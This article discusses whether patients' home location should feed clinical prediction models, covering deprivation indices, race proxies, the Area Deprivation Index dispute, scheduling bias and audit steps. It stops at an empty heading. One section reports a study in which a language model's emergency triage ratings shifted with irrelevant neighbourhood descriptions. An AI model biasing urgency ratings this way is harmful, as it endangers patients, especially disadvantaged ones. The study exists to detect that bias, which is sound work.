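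*Socioeconomic Deprivation and the Incidence of 12 Cardiovascular Diseases*, a study of 1.9 million people in England, offers a cleaner comparison. Adding small-area deprivation to models that used only the patient's age raised the C statistic by 0.8% for women and 0.5% for men. That gain is small, given that age was the only other predictor, but it was larger for some conditions, including coronary deaths in people with no earlier sign of heart disease, whose clinical records would contain little warning.

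The PREVENT equations estimate the risk of heart attack, stroke and heart failure. Their deprivation index is optional because, according to the American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs*, such extras are not clinically needed for everyone and may not be routinely available. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024) reported C statistics of 0.794 for women and 0.757 for men without the extras. Adding the index and two laboratory tests, for urine protein and long-term blood sugar, raised them by 0.004 and 0.005, but how much of that gain came from the index is unknown.

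Location also has a modest effect on one patient's estimate. Krishnan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk*, calculated the ten-year risk of an otherwise average 50-year-old. Moving from the least to the most deprived tenth of areas raises the risk from 1.6% to 2.0% for a woman and from 2.5% to 3.3% for a man. Varying the woman's systolic blood pressure across the range the formula accepts raises her risk from 1.4% to 8.2%.

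A difference of that size matters mainly to people near a treatment threshold. US guidelines from 2025 use a PREVENT risk of 7.5% in deciding when to start blood pressure medication. If the same proportional difference applied, a woman with a 6.5% risk in the least deprived areas would have a risk of about 8.1% in the most deprived, enough to change her treatment.

### Why ranking can stay flat while calibration improves

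Ranking accuracy can improve very little even when a formula gains inputs that clearly matter. When Hippisley-Cox's team added migraine, steroid use, lupus, severe mental illness and other conditions to the previous version of QRISK, the C statistic for women, which measures ranking accuracy, rose from 0.879 to 0.880. Downie (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, found a similar result for unemployment, a social factor recorded for each person. Among 1,998 Black and White adults, unemployed people died of cardiovascular disease at 3.4 times the rate of others with the same PREVENT risk, yet adding unemployment to the formula did not significantly improve its ranking. With only about 55 cardiovascular deaths expected in ten years, the study could easily have missed a small gain.

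Calibration can improve even when the ranking doesn't change at all. Suppose a clinic predicts hospital admissions for four groups of 1,000 patients.

| Group | Predicted risk without location | Predicted risk with location | Patients admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent area, few illnesses | 4% | 3% | 30 |
| Deprived area, some illnesses | 9% | 11% | 110 |
| Affluent area, more illnesses | 16% | 13% | 130 |
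| Deprived area, many illnesses | 20% | 22% | 220 |

Both versions of the model rank the groups in the same order, so both have an AUC of 0.67. Both also correctly predict 490 admissions in total. But without location, the model predicts 290 admissions from deprived areas, where 330 occur, and 200 from affluent areas, where 160 occur. Adding location corrects both predictions.

Whether this matters to patients depends on how the clinic uses the score. If a nurse calls everyone with a risk of at least 10%, adding location means the whole second group also gets a call, including 110 people who would otherwise have gone into hospital without one. If the clinic has only enough staff to call 1,000 people, it will call the last group whether or not the score includes location.

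Schuler and colleagues argued that if neighbourhood data helped any sizeable group of patients, their overall figures would have shown at least a small improvement. But that improvement could be too small to notice. One of their measures, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In the invented clinic, the score would fall only from 0.1034 to 0.1029. Neither they nor the Duke team separated calibration in deprived and affluent areas in their main results, so neither study rules out a benefit of this kind.

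The best evidence for such a benefit is the Scottish comparison that Kimenai and Shah summarised. *Socioeconomic Deprivation* (Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues, 2022) followed 15,506 adults and compared their ten-year cardiovascular risk with the predictions of three scores. Only ASSIGN, a Scottish score, includes area deprivation. The other two were the European SCORE2 and the American Pooled Cohort Equations. The team first adjusted each score to the average risk in the whole group.

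| Score | Most deprived fifth: predicted | Most deprived fifth: observed | Least deprived fifth: predicted | Least deprived fifth: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASSIGN | 8.39% | 9.13% | 6.45% | 6.21% |
| SCORE2 | 4.63% | 6.43% | 4.72% | 3.97% |
| Pooled Cohort Equations | 4.66% | 6.69% | 4.85% | 4.22% |

The fifths divide Scotland's whole population, and the study included fewer people from the most deprived fifth. The two scores without deprivation predicted almost the same risk for the richest and poorest areas, although people in the poorest areas had about 60% more events. ASSIGN's remaining errors were small enough to be due to chance.

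The three scores differ in inputs other than location, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of location. They also count different events, which is why the observed risks differ. When the researchers refitted all three models with deprivation as an input, it made a significant contribution for men. A score that includes deprivation can still become outdated. Before the adjustment, ASSIGN predicted about twice as much disease as occurred, probably because its developers had used data from the 1980s, when heart disease was more common.

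Bhavsar and colleagues describe an American study in which adding patients' own education and income to the Framingham score improved its calibration but not its ranking of patients by risk. They also cite a study of 109,793 Cleveland Clinic patients in which the Pooled Cohort Equations ranked people from affluent neighbourhoods more accurately than people from poor ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure for all patients would hide.

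### What the 2026 studies add

Recent tests of PREVENT mostly support the earlier negative results, and one limits the argument that location improves calibration. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues applied the equations to 161,202 Kaiser Permanente members aged 30 to 39 in Southern California. The equations predicted only 54% of the observed risk for Black members, compared with 96% to 107% for the other groups. Adding the area index didn't improve the ranking of members by risk or reduce this imbalance. Only 0.7% of the members had a cardiovascular event within ten years, so the finding may not apply to older patients, but it shows that an area score won't automatically correct an underestimate for a disadvantaged group.

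Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Deeper Understanding of PREVENT for 10 Year Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Risk*, refitted the PREVENT risk formula to records from 554,675 American adults, with and without social information. Refitting gave the social information a better chance of improving prediction than adding it to the finished formula would have. The changes in ranking and calibration were small, and some were for the worse. It is unclear whether the social information described the patients themselves or their neighbourhoods.

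None of these studies tested a model that learns directly from coordinates or satellite images. Such a model could use details that a deprivation score leaves out, such as a busy road beside the patient's home. *Google Street View-Derived Neighborhood Characteristics in California Associated with Coronary Heart Disease* comes closest. It relates street-level images to heart disease, high blood pressure and diabetes among patients of the University of California, San Francisco. But the study covers associations at one point in time, and the Duke results show that an association does not guarantee better predictions. The negative findings therefore apply to summaries of an area, and whether more detailed location data would improve predictions remains an open question.

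Location could plausibly help predict asthma attacks, since polluted air can trigger them. In *Augmenting electronic health record data with social and environmental determinant of health*, Schreibman, Lactaoen and colleagues (2024) combined the records of 6,656 adults with asthma in Philadelphia with data on air pollution, deprivation and the surroundings of their homes. They found a part of the city where patients had more flare-ups than elsewhere. Data from the health records accounted for 34.0% of the geographical variation in risk, and adding the local data raised this to 66.9%.

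This gain is not directly comparable with the much smaller ones in the Duke table. The Philadelphia figures describe how well a model accounts for differences between parts of the city, whereas the C statistic describes how well a model ranks patients, including patients who live on the same street. In Durham, the tract score raised the C statistic for asthma only from 0.752 to 0.756, although that study had no pollution data. The factors that contributed most to the pattern in Philadelphia were neighbourhood deprivation, race and Medicaid insurance, not pollution. The results could help a city decide where to open an asthma clinic, but they only weakly support including a patient's address in a risk score.

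### Recorded events and actual need

All these tests compare a model's predictions with recorded events, and a hospital can record an event only if the patient reaches care. In Durham, patients from poorer tracts had emergency visits and hospital admissions sooner than others, but patients from better-off tracts had their next outpatient visit sooner. This was probably because they could get appointments more easily, not because they were sicker.

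Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people in two neighbourhoods need to see a specialist. In the rich neighbourhood 80 of them manage it, and in the poor one 50 do. A model without location would predict a 6.5% chance of a visit for everyone. With location it would predict 8% and 5%, which matches the records exactly. If the hospital then treated the score as a measure of need, it would send more help to the rich neighbourhood, although need is the same in both. Here location makes the prediction more accurate and the measure of need worse. (Health spending has a similar flaw, because people who can't get care don't run up bills.)

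This problem affects deaths less, because the state records them whether or not the person ever saw a doctor. Emergency admissions probably fall somewhere in between. A hospital should therefore be most cautious about using location when the outcome is an appointment, a test or a referral, because these depend heavily on the patient's access to care.

The inputs can be distorted in the same way. The Duke team counted how often each patient had had laboratory tests rather than using the results, because many patients had never had the tests. This is a sensible way to predict events, since doctors test people they are worried about. But a patient who can't get to a clinic will have few tests and may look healthy.

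The studies also leave out many of the people whose need is hardest to detect. The Duke study included only patients who had used the health system in the previous year. Everyone in the main Kaiser analysis had health insurance. The QRISK3 study excluded the 0.4% of patients who had no Townsend score, some because they had moved into newly built houses and others because they were homeless.

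## How location stands in for race and income

If every census tract in Chicago had the same mix of residents, Ellen Marsh's address would reveal nothing about her race.

### Segregation and the redlining maps

Federal lending policy helped keep racial groups apart. In the 1930s the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, a New Deal agency, graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by lending risk, which it judged largely by residents' race and ethnicity. Its maps coloured grade A areas green and grade D areas, the riskiest, red. Decades of low investment in the red areas followed, and the practice became known as redlining.

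In *Association Between Historical Neighborhood Redlining and Cardiovascular Outcomes Among US Veterans*, Deo, Motairek and colleagues (2023) studied people who live in those areas now. They matched the census tract of each of 79,997 veterans with diseased arteries to its old redlining grade and followed the veterans for a median of four years.

| Grade in the 1930s | Black patients | White patients | Average deprivation score of tract (0 to 1) |
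|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.2% | 68.2% | 0.38 |
| B | 33.1% | 60.6% | 0.42 |
| C | 34.2% | 58.8% | 0.44 |
| D | 47.2% | 45.6% | 0.49 |

The agency stopped colouring its maps in the 1940s, yet race and deprivation still follow the grades.

Before any adjustment, patients in grade D and grade A areas had heart attacks, strokes, limb emergencies or deaths at about the same rate. But grade A patients were three years older on average, which probably hid a difference. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, the rate was 14% higher in grade D. When they also adjusted for existing illnesses and the tract's deprivation score, the excess fell to 6%. So more than half of the excess linked to the old grade overlapped with information that a hospital can record in other ways.

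The study can't separate the effect of the maps from that of the segregation that already existed when the agency drew them. It also did not account for where patients had lived before, and nearly all of them were men with access to veterans' health care.

### Why deleting race leaves it in the address

The legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, whom Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes, call this problem "redundant encoding", meaning that other data already contain the characteristic that someone has removed. Princeton Review, for example, charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring, depending on the customer's area. The company probably didn't intend to charge Asian customers more, but journalists found that customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely as others to be offered higher prices, whatever their income.

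How much racial information survives depends on how segregated the areas are. Suppose a clinic's Black patients miss 20% of their appointments and its other patients miss 10%, perhaps because fewer of the Black patients have paid leave. Half the patients come from a tract that is 90% Black and half from a tract that is 10% Black. A model that receives the tract but not race will predict

- 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 10% = 19% for everyone in the first tract
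- 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% for everyone in the other

The average prediction is then 18.2% for Black patients and 11.8% for the rest. Deleting race has removed only 3.6 points of the 10-point gap. It has also created a new error, because a patient in the first tract who isn't Black now gets a prediction of 19% when the true figure is 10%. If both tracts were half Black, the model would predict 15% for everyone.

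Removing every input that encodes race often also removes information relevant to the decision. Barocas and Selbst therefore think the only sure way to protect a disadvantaged group makes the predictions less accurate for everyone.

### A test for revealing areas

Sharma offers a way to measure how much an input reveals, and another to reduce it. The test looks for the area where the group's share is highest and converts that share into a Bayes factor, which is the number of times likelier a member of the group is to live there than a non-member. If 30% of a hospital's patients are Black, but 90% of those in one tract are, then

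Bayes factor = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 9 × 2.33 = 21

The hospital compares this factor with a limit it chooses. Sharma uses 19 for illustration, so the tract would fail. In the redlining study, the same calculation gives living in a grade D area a factor of only about 1.5 for Black veterans, so a broad historical grade reveals far less than a single segregated tract.

A fixed limit on the share would treat groups unequally. To reach a 95% share, the odds must rise by a factor of 614 for a group that makes up 3% of patients, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80%, so small minorities would almost never trigger the limit. Fixing the factor at 19 instead sets the limit at a share of 37% for the 3% group, 89% for a group that makes up 30%, and 99% for the 80% group.

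A tract can also seem to reveal race by chance. If a hospital had only three patients in each of 700 tracts, about 19 tracts would have only Black patients even without segregation. Sharma therefore suggests ignoring very small areas and using a cautious lower estimate of the share. For a tract where 90 of 100 patients are Black, that estimate is about 84%, which lowers the factor from 21 to about 12.

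Measures that average over all patients can miss such a tract. In a hypothetical city of 100 tracts with equal numbers of patients, one tract is 90% Black and the rest are about 29% Black. Living in the first tract would predict whether a patient is Black with an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than chance, because 97% of Black patients live elsewhere. Sharma found the same pattern in simulated data, where an input had an AUC of 0.52 although 91% of the people in one range of its values belonged to the group. In a census dataset, 93% of the 106 people born in Jamaica were Black, but the AUC for being born there was 0.50.

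Many American cities have dozens of heavily segregated tracts, and an average measure would easily detect this segregation. The test matters more for a region that is mostly mixed but has a few pockets where one group is concentrated.

A high factor does not prove that a model uses the area as a substitute for race. Suppose the tract that is 90% Black lies beside a motorway and the fumes cause asthma attacks. The tract would not be a proxy under a definition from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because it predicts asthma for a reason other than who lives there. But Sharma's test would flag it. Sharma considers the Federal Reserve's definition insufficient in practice, partly because the same input could be a proxy for one outcome and not for another. A hospital would still want to know why the tract predicts asthma before removing it from the model, regardless of the tract's legal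 status.

### Altering the input instead of removing it

A lender can reduce what an input reveals without deleting it. Length of credit history, for example, gives away an applicant's age, but a lender could cap it so that the longest histories all look the same. Sharma's adjuster is a more general version of this. Applied to a deprivation score, it would work as follows:

1. A small model receives the patient's other inputs, such as age and diagnoses, and calculates a correction to add to the score.
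2. During training, the software sorts patients into bands by corrected score and finds the band with the highest share of the group.
3. It changes the corrections to lower that share, with a penalty that keeps them small.
4. In use, the software corrects each new patient's score without knowing the patient's race.

In simulations, the adjuster lowered the highest group share by between 35% and 72%. Where the input was a strong predictor and revealing enough to fail the test, the corrected version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that would have been lost by deleting it. Sharma also tried the method on California census data, using education to predict income. People who gave their race as "some other race" made up 12% of the sample but 29% of those without a high-school diploma, a factor of about 3. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjuster kept 51% to 89%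 of that difference while cutting the factor to between 1.2 and 2.4. Adding random noise worked much less well, since enough noise to bring the factor down to 2.6 removed about nine-tenths of the benefit of including education.

These are good results for single inputs, but several inputs that each pass the test can still reveal race in combination. Sharma acknowledges this problem and leaves it to checks on outcomes. The research comes from lending, and Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart paid for the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

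Nobody has yet shown that the adjuster is worth using on patients' locations. It adds a correction to a number, so it could change a deprivation score or a distance but not a tract code, which is a label. Marsh's corrected score would depend partly on her age and diagnoses. Two neighbours could then have different scores, and a nurse could no longer read either score as a description of the neighbourhood. There may also be little accuracy to preserve, since the tract score's largest gain in the Duke study was 0.008.

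A more serious concern is that the adjustment might worsen calibration. In the Scottish comparison, the heart-risk score that included deprivation was the only one that did not clearly underestimate risk in the poorest areas. If an adjuster shifted deprivation scores until race no longer distinguished any band, the heart-risk score might underestimate risk in those areas again, and the AUC would hardly change. A convincing test in health care would use patients' self-reported race, compare calibration in poor and rich areas before and after the adjustment, and check which patients got help as a result.

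### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The link between race and place is strong enough that researchers routinely use it to fill in missing data. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, combines the racial make-up of a surname with that of an area. *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames* explains that the surname figures usually come from a Census Bureau list of about 160,000 names, each of which at least 100 people share. The calculation for each group is

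surname share × area share ÷ national share

and dividing each result by their total turns them into probabilities. Suppose a quarter of the people with Marsh's surname are Black and she lives in a tract that is 90% Black. With invented surname and tract figures and rough national ones, the calculation looks like this:

| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the surname | 25% | 70% | 5% |
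| Residents of the tract | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| National population | 12% | 58% | 30% |
| Surname × tract ÷ national | 1.875 | 0.060 | 0.008 |
| Estimated probability | 96% | 3% | under 1% |

If she moved to a tract that was 5% Black, 85% White and 10% other, the change of address alone would lower the estimated probability that she is Black to 9%. The method assumes that, within each racial group, a person's surname is unrelated to the tract they live in.

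*Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites C statistics of 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest groups when race is estimated from surname and address together. An address alone would be less accurate. Estimates are also much less accurate for smaller groups. *The dilemma of using racial and ethnic categories in biomedical research* cites a study of datasets that assigned race in various ways, some with methods of this kind. The datasets misclassified more than 80% of people who described themselves as American Indian or Alaska Native. Any audit that relies on estimated race is subject to such errors.

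BISG is meant to estimate the make-up of a population. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* adds up the probabilities across all claimants and warns that the method is not designed to label individuals. The medical debt study, however, gave each borrower the single most probable label, a rule that would label Marsh Black in one tract and White in the other.

Health organisations use such estimates because they often don't know patients' race. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Out-of-Pocket Spending for Maternity Care* describes a large Massachusetts insurer that had self-reported race for only 19% of its members. The insurer estimated race for the rest from their full names and addresses, with help from the state's vaccine registry. Sharma warns that an organisation can't use estimates like these to test whether ZIP codes reveal race, because it has already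 used location to produce them.

### When an area describes its residents badly

Location can reveal a patient's race quite well and still be a poor guide to income or education. Makkad, Saini and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Racial Fairness of Individual- and Community-Level Proxies of Socioeconomic Status*, using data on 1,257,391 children born in Ohio between 2012 and 2021. They treated the birth parent's education, taken from birth records, as the true measure of the family's socioeconomic position, and counted less than 12 years of schooling as low education. They then tested two substitutes that hospitals often use: a deprivation index for the home's census tract and whether the family had private insurance.

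The index classified 61% of the children of less educated parents as living in a deprived area, but also 26% of the other children. Because only about 13% of parents had low education, roughly three-quarters of the children in deprived areas had a parent who had finished high school. Among the children of less educated parents, 92% lacked private insurance, but so did 40% of the others. Both substitutes for parental education worked differently for Black and White children.

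| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Less educated parent, in a deprived area | 81.1% | 53.7% |
| More educated parent, in a deprived area | 59.6% | 19.0% |
| Less educated parent, no private insurance | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| More educated parent, no private insurance | 73.0% | 33.0% |

A model that uses the deprivation index will therefore classify most Black children of more educated parents as deprived and miss almost half the White children of less educated parents. Segregation produces much of this pattern. Black children whose parents had studied beyond high school lived in tracts with a median deprivation score of 0.44, the same median as for White children whose parents had not finished high school.

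Makkad and colleagues interpret the difference as an error that exaggerates the deprivation of Black children. The error could also lead later studies to underestimate how much poverty affects Black children's health, if they wrongly class many healthy, better-off Black children as poor.

Some of these apparent errors may reflect real disadvantage that parents' education doesn't capture. Among Black children whose parents had studied beyond high school, 62.5% had no private insurance, compared with 21.5% of White children with similarly educated parents. Most families without private insurance were on Medicaid, so many of these Black families probably had low incomes despite the parents' education. The Ohio figures show that the index is a poor substitute for parents' education, but not how many of the children it marks as deprived are actually well off.

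Which measure works better also depends on the outcome. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Linking Health Records to Census Bureau Data Identifies Better Ways* (2026) reports that area deprivation better predicted high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, while individual measures such as education better predicted deaths.

### The dispute over the Area Deprivation Index

The best-performing index in the Census Bureau's comparison was a version of the Area Deprivation Index built as its inventor, Gopal Singh, intended. Most researchers have used a different version, from the University of Wisconsin's Neighborhood Atlas, which critics say mostly measures house prices.

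Singh assigned each of 17 census measures a weight meant for standardized values, like the z terms in the Townsend formula. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the Wisconsin index from census data and concluded that its makers had applied the weights to raw figures, adding dollars and fractions in the same sum. The table shows three of the 17 measures, each at the threshold for the most deprived 15% of areas, and omits plus and minus signs.

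| Measure | Raw value × weight | Share of raw score | Share if standardized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median home value | $96,800 × 0.0688 = 6,660 | 64.1% | 4.5% |
| Median income | $36,854 × 0.0977 = 3,601 | 34.7% | 7.8% |
| Residents in poverty | 0.21 × 0.0977 = 0.02 | under 0.01% | 7.1% |

On these weights, an increase in an area's share of poor residents from zero to 100% would change its score as much as a $1.42 drop in the value of the typical home. Petterson's unstandardized reconstruction had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published rankings, and a version with only home value and income matched them just as well. A properly standardized version had a correlation of only 0.72 with the published index.

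Home values are an especially poor measure for renters like Marsh. The census figure covers only owner-occupied homes, so where nearly everyone rents, a few expensive houses can make the whole block group look well off. Such estimates are also very imprecise, with an average margin of error of about $105,000 in the tenth of block groups with the fewest owners.

The index's error varies by place and by race. Edward Hannan's team found that the index ranked parts of downstate New York with high poverty and unemployment among the least deprived because homes there are expensive, according to the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed*. In the University of Michigan School of Public Health's *How measures of community need misread rural and urban areas*, two researchers explain that the index understates need in expensive urban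 areas with mostly minority residents and overstates it in mostly white rural areas. When they standardized the index's inputs, the share of areas on which it disagreed with the Social Vulnerability Index fell from 13.1% to 3.0%.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, has used the index to adjust payments. One scheme bases advance payments to groups of doctors and hospitals partly on how many of their patients live in the most deprived 15% of areas. No block group in Washington, DC, qualified on the published index, but Petterson calculates that 16% would on a standardized version. In California the share would rise from 1.5% to 16.0%, while in Kansas it would fall from 30% to 13.2%. Patients can also count towards these payments because of their own low income, so groups in a city with no qualifying areas could still receive some of the money.

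Another Medicare program, ACO REACH, raises or lowers a provider group's spending target according to its patients' social need. RevCycleIntelligence reports that for 2024 Medicare planned to add $30 a month for each patient in the neediest tenth and subtract $10 a month for each patient in the least needy three-tenths, a difference of up to $480 per patient per year. The need score combined the area index with whether the patient received a low-income subsidy.

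The Wisconsin researchers rejected the criticism in July 2023. In a passage Petterson quotes, they called their critics' statements "opinions without a well-validated and thoroughly evaluated alternative solution" and pointed to nearly 1,000 peer-reviewed articles that had used the index. The Center for Health Disparities Research's *The Area Deprivation Index Is The Most Scientifically Validated Social Exposome Tool* counts nearly 1,500 publications linking it to health outcomes. Petterson replies that almost any reasonable measure of deprivation is associated with health, because the measures are so closely related. The number of studies doesn't resolve the specific objection, since an index can predict illness across the country and still rank poor districts of New York wrongly.

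The Wisconsin team released a new version the same month, with a statistical correction for small samples. Petterson found that the new version changed the ranking of 89% of block groups, but the absolute value of its correlation with home values fell only from 0.98 to 0.94.

A stronger argument on the Wisconsin side is that a correction raising some areas' rankings lowers others', because the index ranks areas against each other. For 2024, Medicare replaced the national ranking in ACO REACH with an average of national and state rankings, which helped poor areas in expensive states. *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities* (Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2024), by a team from the centre that publishes the index, examined the effects. According to AJMC's *CMMI's Latest Payment Models Address Health Disparities, but Challenges Remain*, 45% of block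 groups in California gained, while 60% in Mississippi and 74% in Puerto Rico lost. Powell's team warned against basing national policy on particular cities, and noted that some interested parties have more influence than others. This is a fair objection to averaging in state rankings, but it doesn't justify leaving the index's inputs unstandardized.

In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) compared the published index with their own corrected version, which also updates Singh's weights and income thresholds. The two differed by at least 20 percentile points in 26% of block groups. They also tested how well each index explained differences in life expectancy between census tracts. In the roughly three-quarters of tracts where the indices were less than 20 points apart, neither explained significantly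 more. In tracts where they were at least 40 points apart, which have about 13 million residents, the corrected index explained 6.6 percentage points more of the variation. The choice of index therefore matters little for much research but a good deal in the places where the payments are in dispute.

Both sides have a stake in the argument. The Wisconsin team maintains the published index, Gladish and colleagues created its proposed replacement, and Petterson and Phillips helped develop another alternative, the Social Deprivation Index.

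Medicare has largely accepted the technical criticism. It announced a new area measure for use in ACO REACH in 2025, and *The development of the Community Deprivation Index* (Robst, Cogburn and colleagues, 2024) describes a revised index intended to correct the lack of standardization. Gladish and colleagues object that outsiders can't inspect how Medicare's index works. According to the Michigan researchers, many state agencies, local health departments and researchers still use older measures, so a hospital that stores a deprivation score for Marsh needs to record its index and version.

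## Effects on patients' care, and how to audit for them

A model can pick up race and income from patients' addresses, but this affects their care only when someone acts on its scores. Researchers have rarely traced the whole path from a home address to a longer wait or a missed offer of help, and the best-known case seems to have ended before it affected any patient.

### The Chicago length-of-stay model

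The University of Chicago's hospital apparently never used the model that would have sent case managers mainly to patients from richer, whiter neighbourhoods. In an interview with the university, Marshall Chin describes only what the algorithm "would have" done and mentions no patient who lost help because of it. The analysts noticed the problem themselves and "were horrified". They took it to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, then pushed for formal equity checks on later algorithms.

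The interview by Wood (2018) appeared a day after the journal article it discusses, *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), which Chin co-wrote. The article presents the case as a thought experiment: "Imagine that a hospital created a model". It therefore doesn't prove that a hospital misdirected its case managers. Neither account reports how much the ZIP code improved the model's accuracy or how many patients would have gone without help.

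A test of accuracy alone would have approved this model, so somebody had to look at which patients would get a case manager.

### Overbooking and waiting times

Clinics overbook because some patients won't turn up. Scheduling software predicts each patient's chance of coming, then searches for the schedule that minimizes a weighted sum of patients' waiting time and the doctor's idle time and overtime.

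In *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (2022), Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues explain the result with five patients and four half-hour slots. The efficient schedule double-books the two patients least likely to attend and puts the next least likely in the slot after them. The average waits below are based on invented probabilities and assume that every visit lasts exactly half an hour.

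| Slot | Patient | Chance of coming | Average wait for those who come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | A | 90% | none |
| 9:30 | D and E | 50% each | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:00 | C | 50% | 7.5 minutes |
| 10:30 | B | 90% | 3.75 minutes |

If the clinic double-books D and E, both show up only 25% of the time. If it double-booked A and B instead, both would do so 81% of the time, so the software's choice makes sense for the clinic. But in the paper's example, patients C, D and E are Black and A and B are not. This reflects the fact that Black patients in the United States miss more appointments, partly for reasons linked to low income.

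Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied a large specialty clinic where this was the case. They found that standard scheduling methods make Black patients wait about 30% longer than others. The data covered about 40,000 appointments, according to Jercich's news report, *Study*. The 30% seems to come from schedules the researchers computed from the clinic's data, not from measured waits.

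The team then tried several remedies, two of which change the predictions and two of which change what the software tries to minimise.

| Method | Extra wait for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| Standard software | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same chance of coming | none | 14% |
| Predict without ZIP code, marital status or employment | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the waits of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
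| Minimise the waits of the racial group expected to wait longest | not significant | 1% |

Removing ZIP code and the other social inputs cut the gap by about two-thirds, but it is unclear how much of that came from ZIP code alone. A gap remained because past missed appointments also correlate with race. The San Francisco team had suspected the same of its own model. Removing the inputs also reduced the clinic's efficiency four times as much as the last remedy did, which keeps every input and all the accuracy. Presumably many schedules are almost equally efficient, so the software can choose a fairer one.

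That remedy requires the clinic to record each patient's race and use it when assigning slots, which some clinics will be reluctant to do. The federal rule on biased decision tools leaves out scheduling, so clinics may never have to check for the gap. If nobody checks, the gap could grow, because patients who wait longer have less reason to come back, and each missed visit lowers their predicted chance of coming to the next one.

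### Neighbourhood descriptions in emergency triage

A language model can receive a patient's neighbourhood as a sentence instead of a tract number or a score. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested whether such sentences change how urgent a model rates a case. Zhang used records of 220 emergency visits to a Boston hospital and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model received each patient's age, gender, race, main complaint and vital signs, and rated the case on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 that most US emergency departments use.

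Zhang repeated each case with one sentence added. The sentences came in 32 pairs, each with a favourable and an unfavourable version, and seven pairs described the area where the patient lived. One of these seven placed the patient in either a well-resourced neighbourhood or an area with high poverty, and others described local income, crime, air quality and access to healthy food. Zhang instructed the model to apply only standard triage principles, so the added sentences should not have affected its answers.

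The two versions produced significantly different average ratings for 24 of the 32 pairs, while chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Zhang names neighbourhood deprivation among the cues that bias the model, but the 24 pairs include sentences on other subjects, so the total doesn't measure deprivation's effect. Some of the 32 pairs also describe drug use or a recent hospital stay, which a triage nurse might reasonably consider. Even distance can matter medically if a patient spent an hour on the road with chest pain.

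Some sentences moved the rating in the same direction whether their content was good or bad, so a hospital can't solve the problem by deleting only the unflattering descriptions. The experiment also found that an ordinary detail, arrival by ambulance, was linked to race. The model treated it as a sign of severity, and white patients in the hospital's data were more likely to arrive that way than Black patients with the same triage rating.

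This is a small study by a single author at a high school, and the model it tested is old by late 2026. No hospital was using the model for triage in this way. Newer models may respond less, or differently. Any hospital that wants a language model to help with triage can repeat the test on its own system, since it takes only 14,300 queries (220 cases in 65 versions each).

### Six steps of an audit

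In Chicago the problem was the use of the prediction, at the specialty clinic it was what the software minimised, and in the triage test it was the model's response to words. A single check would not find all of these. An audit of a model that uses home location could go through six steps:

1. Name the decision that staff will base on the score.
2. Check that the outcome the model predicts means the same thing for every group of patients.
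3. Compare calibration and missed cases by race and by neighbourhood deprivation.
4. Retrain the model without location and see whose predictions change.
5. Swap the location in the finished model while holding everything else fixed.
6. Repeat the comparisons once staff are using the model.

### The decision and the target

Naming the decision means writing down what a high score leads to, how many patients staff can help and where the cutoff lies. In Chicago, this would have been enough to alert the hospital to a problem, because it planned to help the patients with the shortest predicted stays.

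The purpose of a score determines which errors matter. Rajkomar and colleagues recommend comparing missed cases when a model warns of patients who are about to deteriorate, because a missed patient gets no rescue team. If a high score leads to a biopsy, false alarms matter more. And if alerts are wrong more often for one group, staff may learn to ignore that group's alerts. Choosing the measure before seeing the results also keeps an auditor from picking the most flattering one. But a score may later be used for a purpose that nobody wrote down, and the audit would then have to start again.

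The second step is to check the target, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined an algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Medical Device Network explains that the algorithm favoured healthier white patients over sicker Black ones because it relied on past health costs, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Removing ZIP codes would not have corrected this, because the model had learned to predict the wrong outcome.

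Rajkomar and colleagues call this label bias and give another example, a model that decides when to summon a heart catheterisation team. If doctors used to send too few Black women for the procedure, a model that reproduces their decisions perfectly will also send too few. An auditor can check for this bias by comparing the target with a measure that depends less on access to care, such as deaths or the number of chronic illnesses.

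Sometimes auditors have no accurate measure to check a model against. Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff misjudged the urgency of about a third of the most serious cases, and Black men were more likely than white women to have their urgency rated too low. If an auditor treated the nurse's rating as correct, a model could score well by repeating those mistakes.

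### Calibration and missed cases

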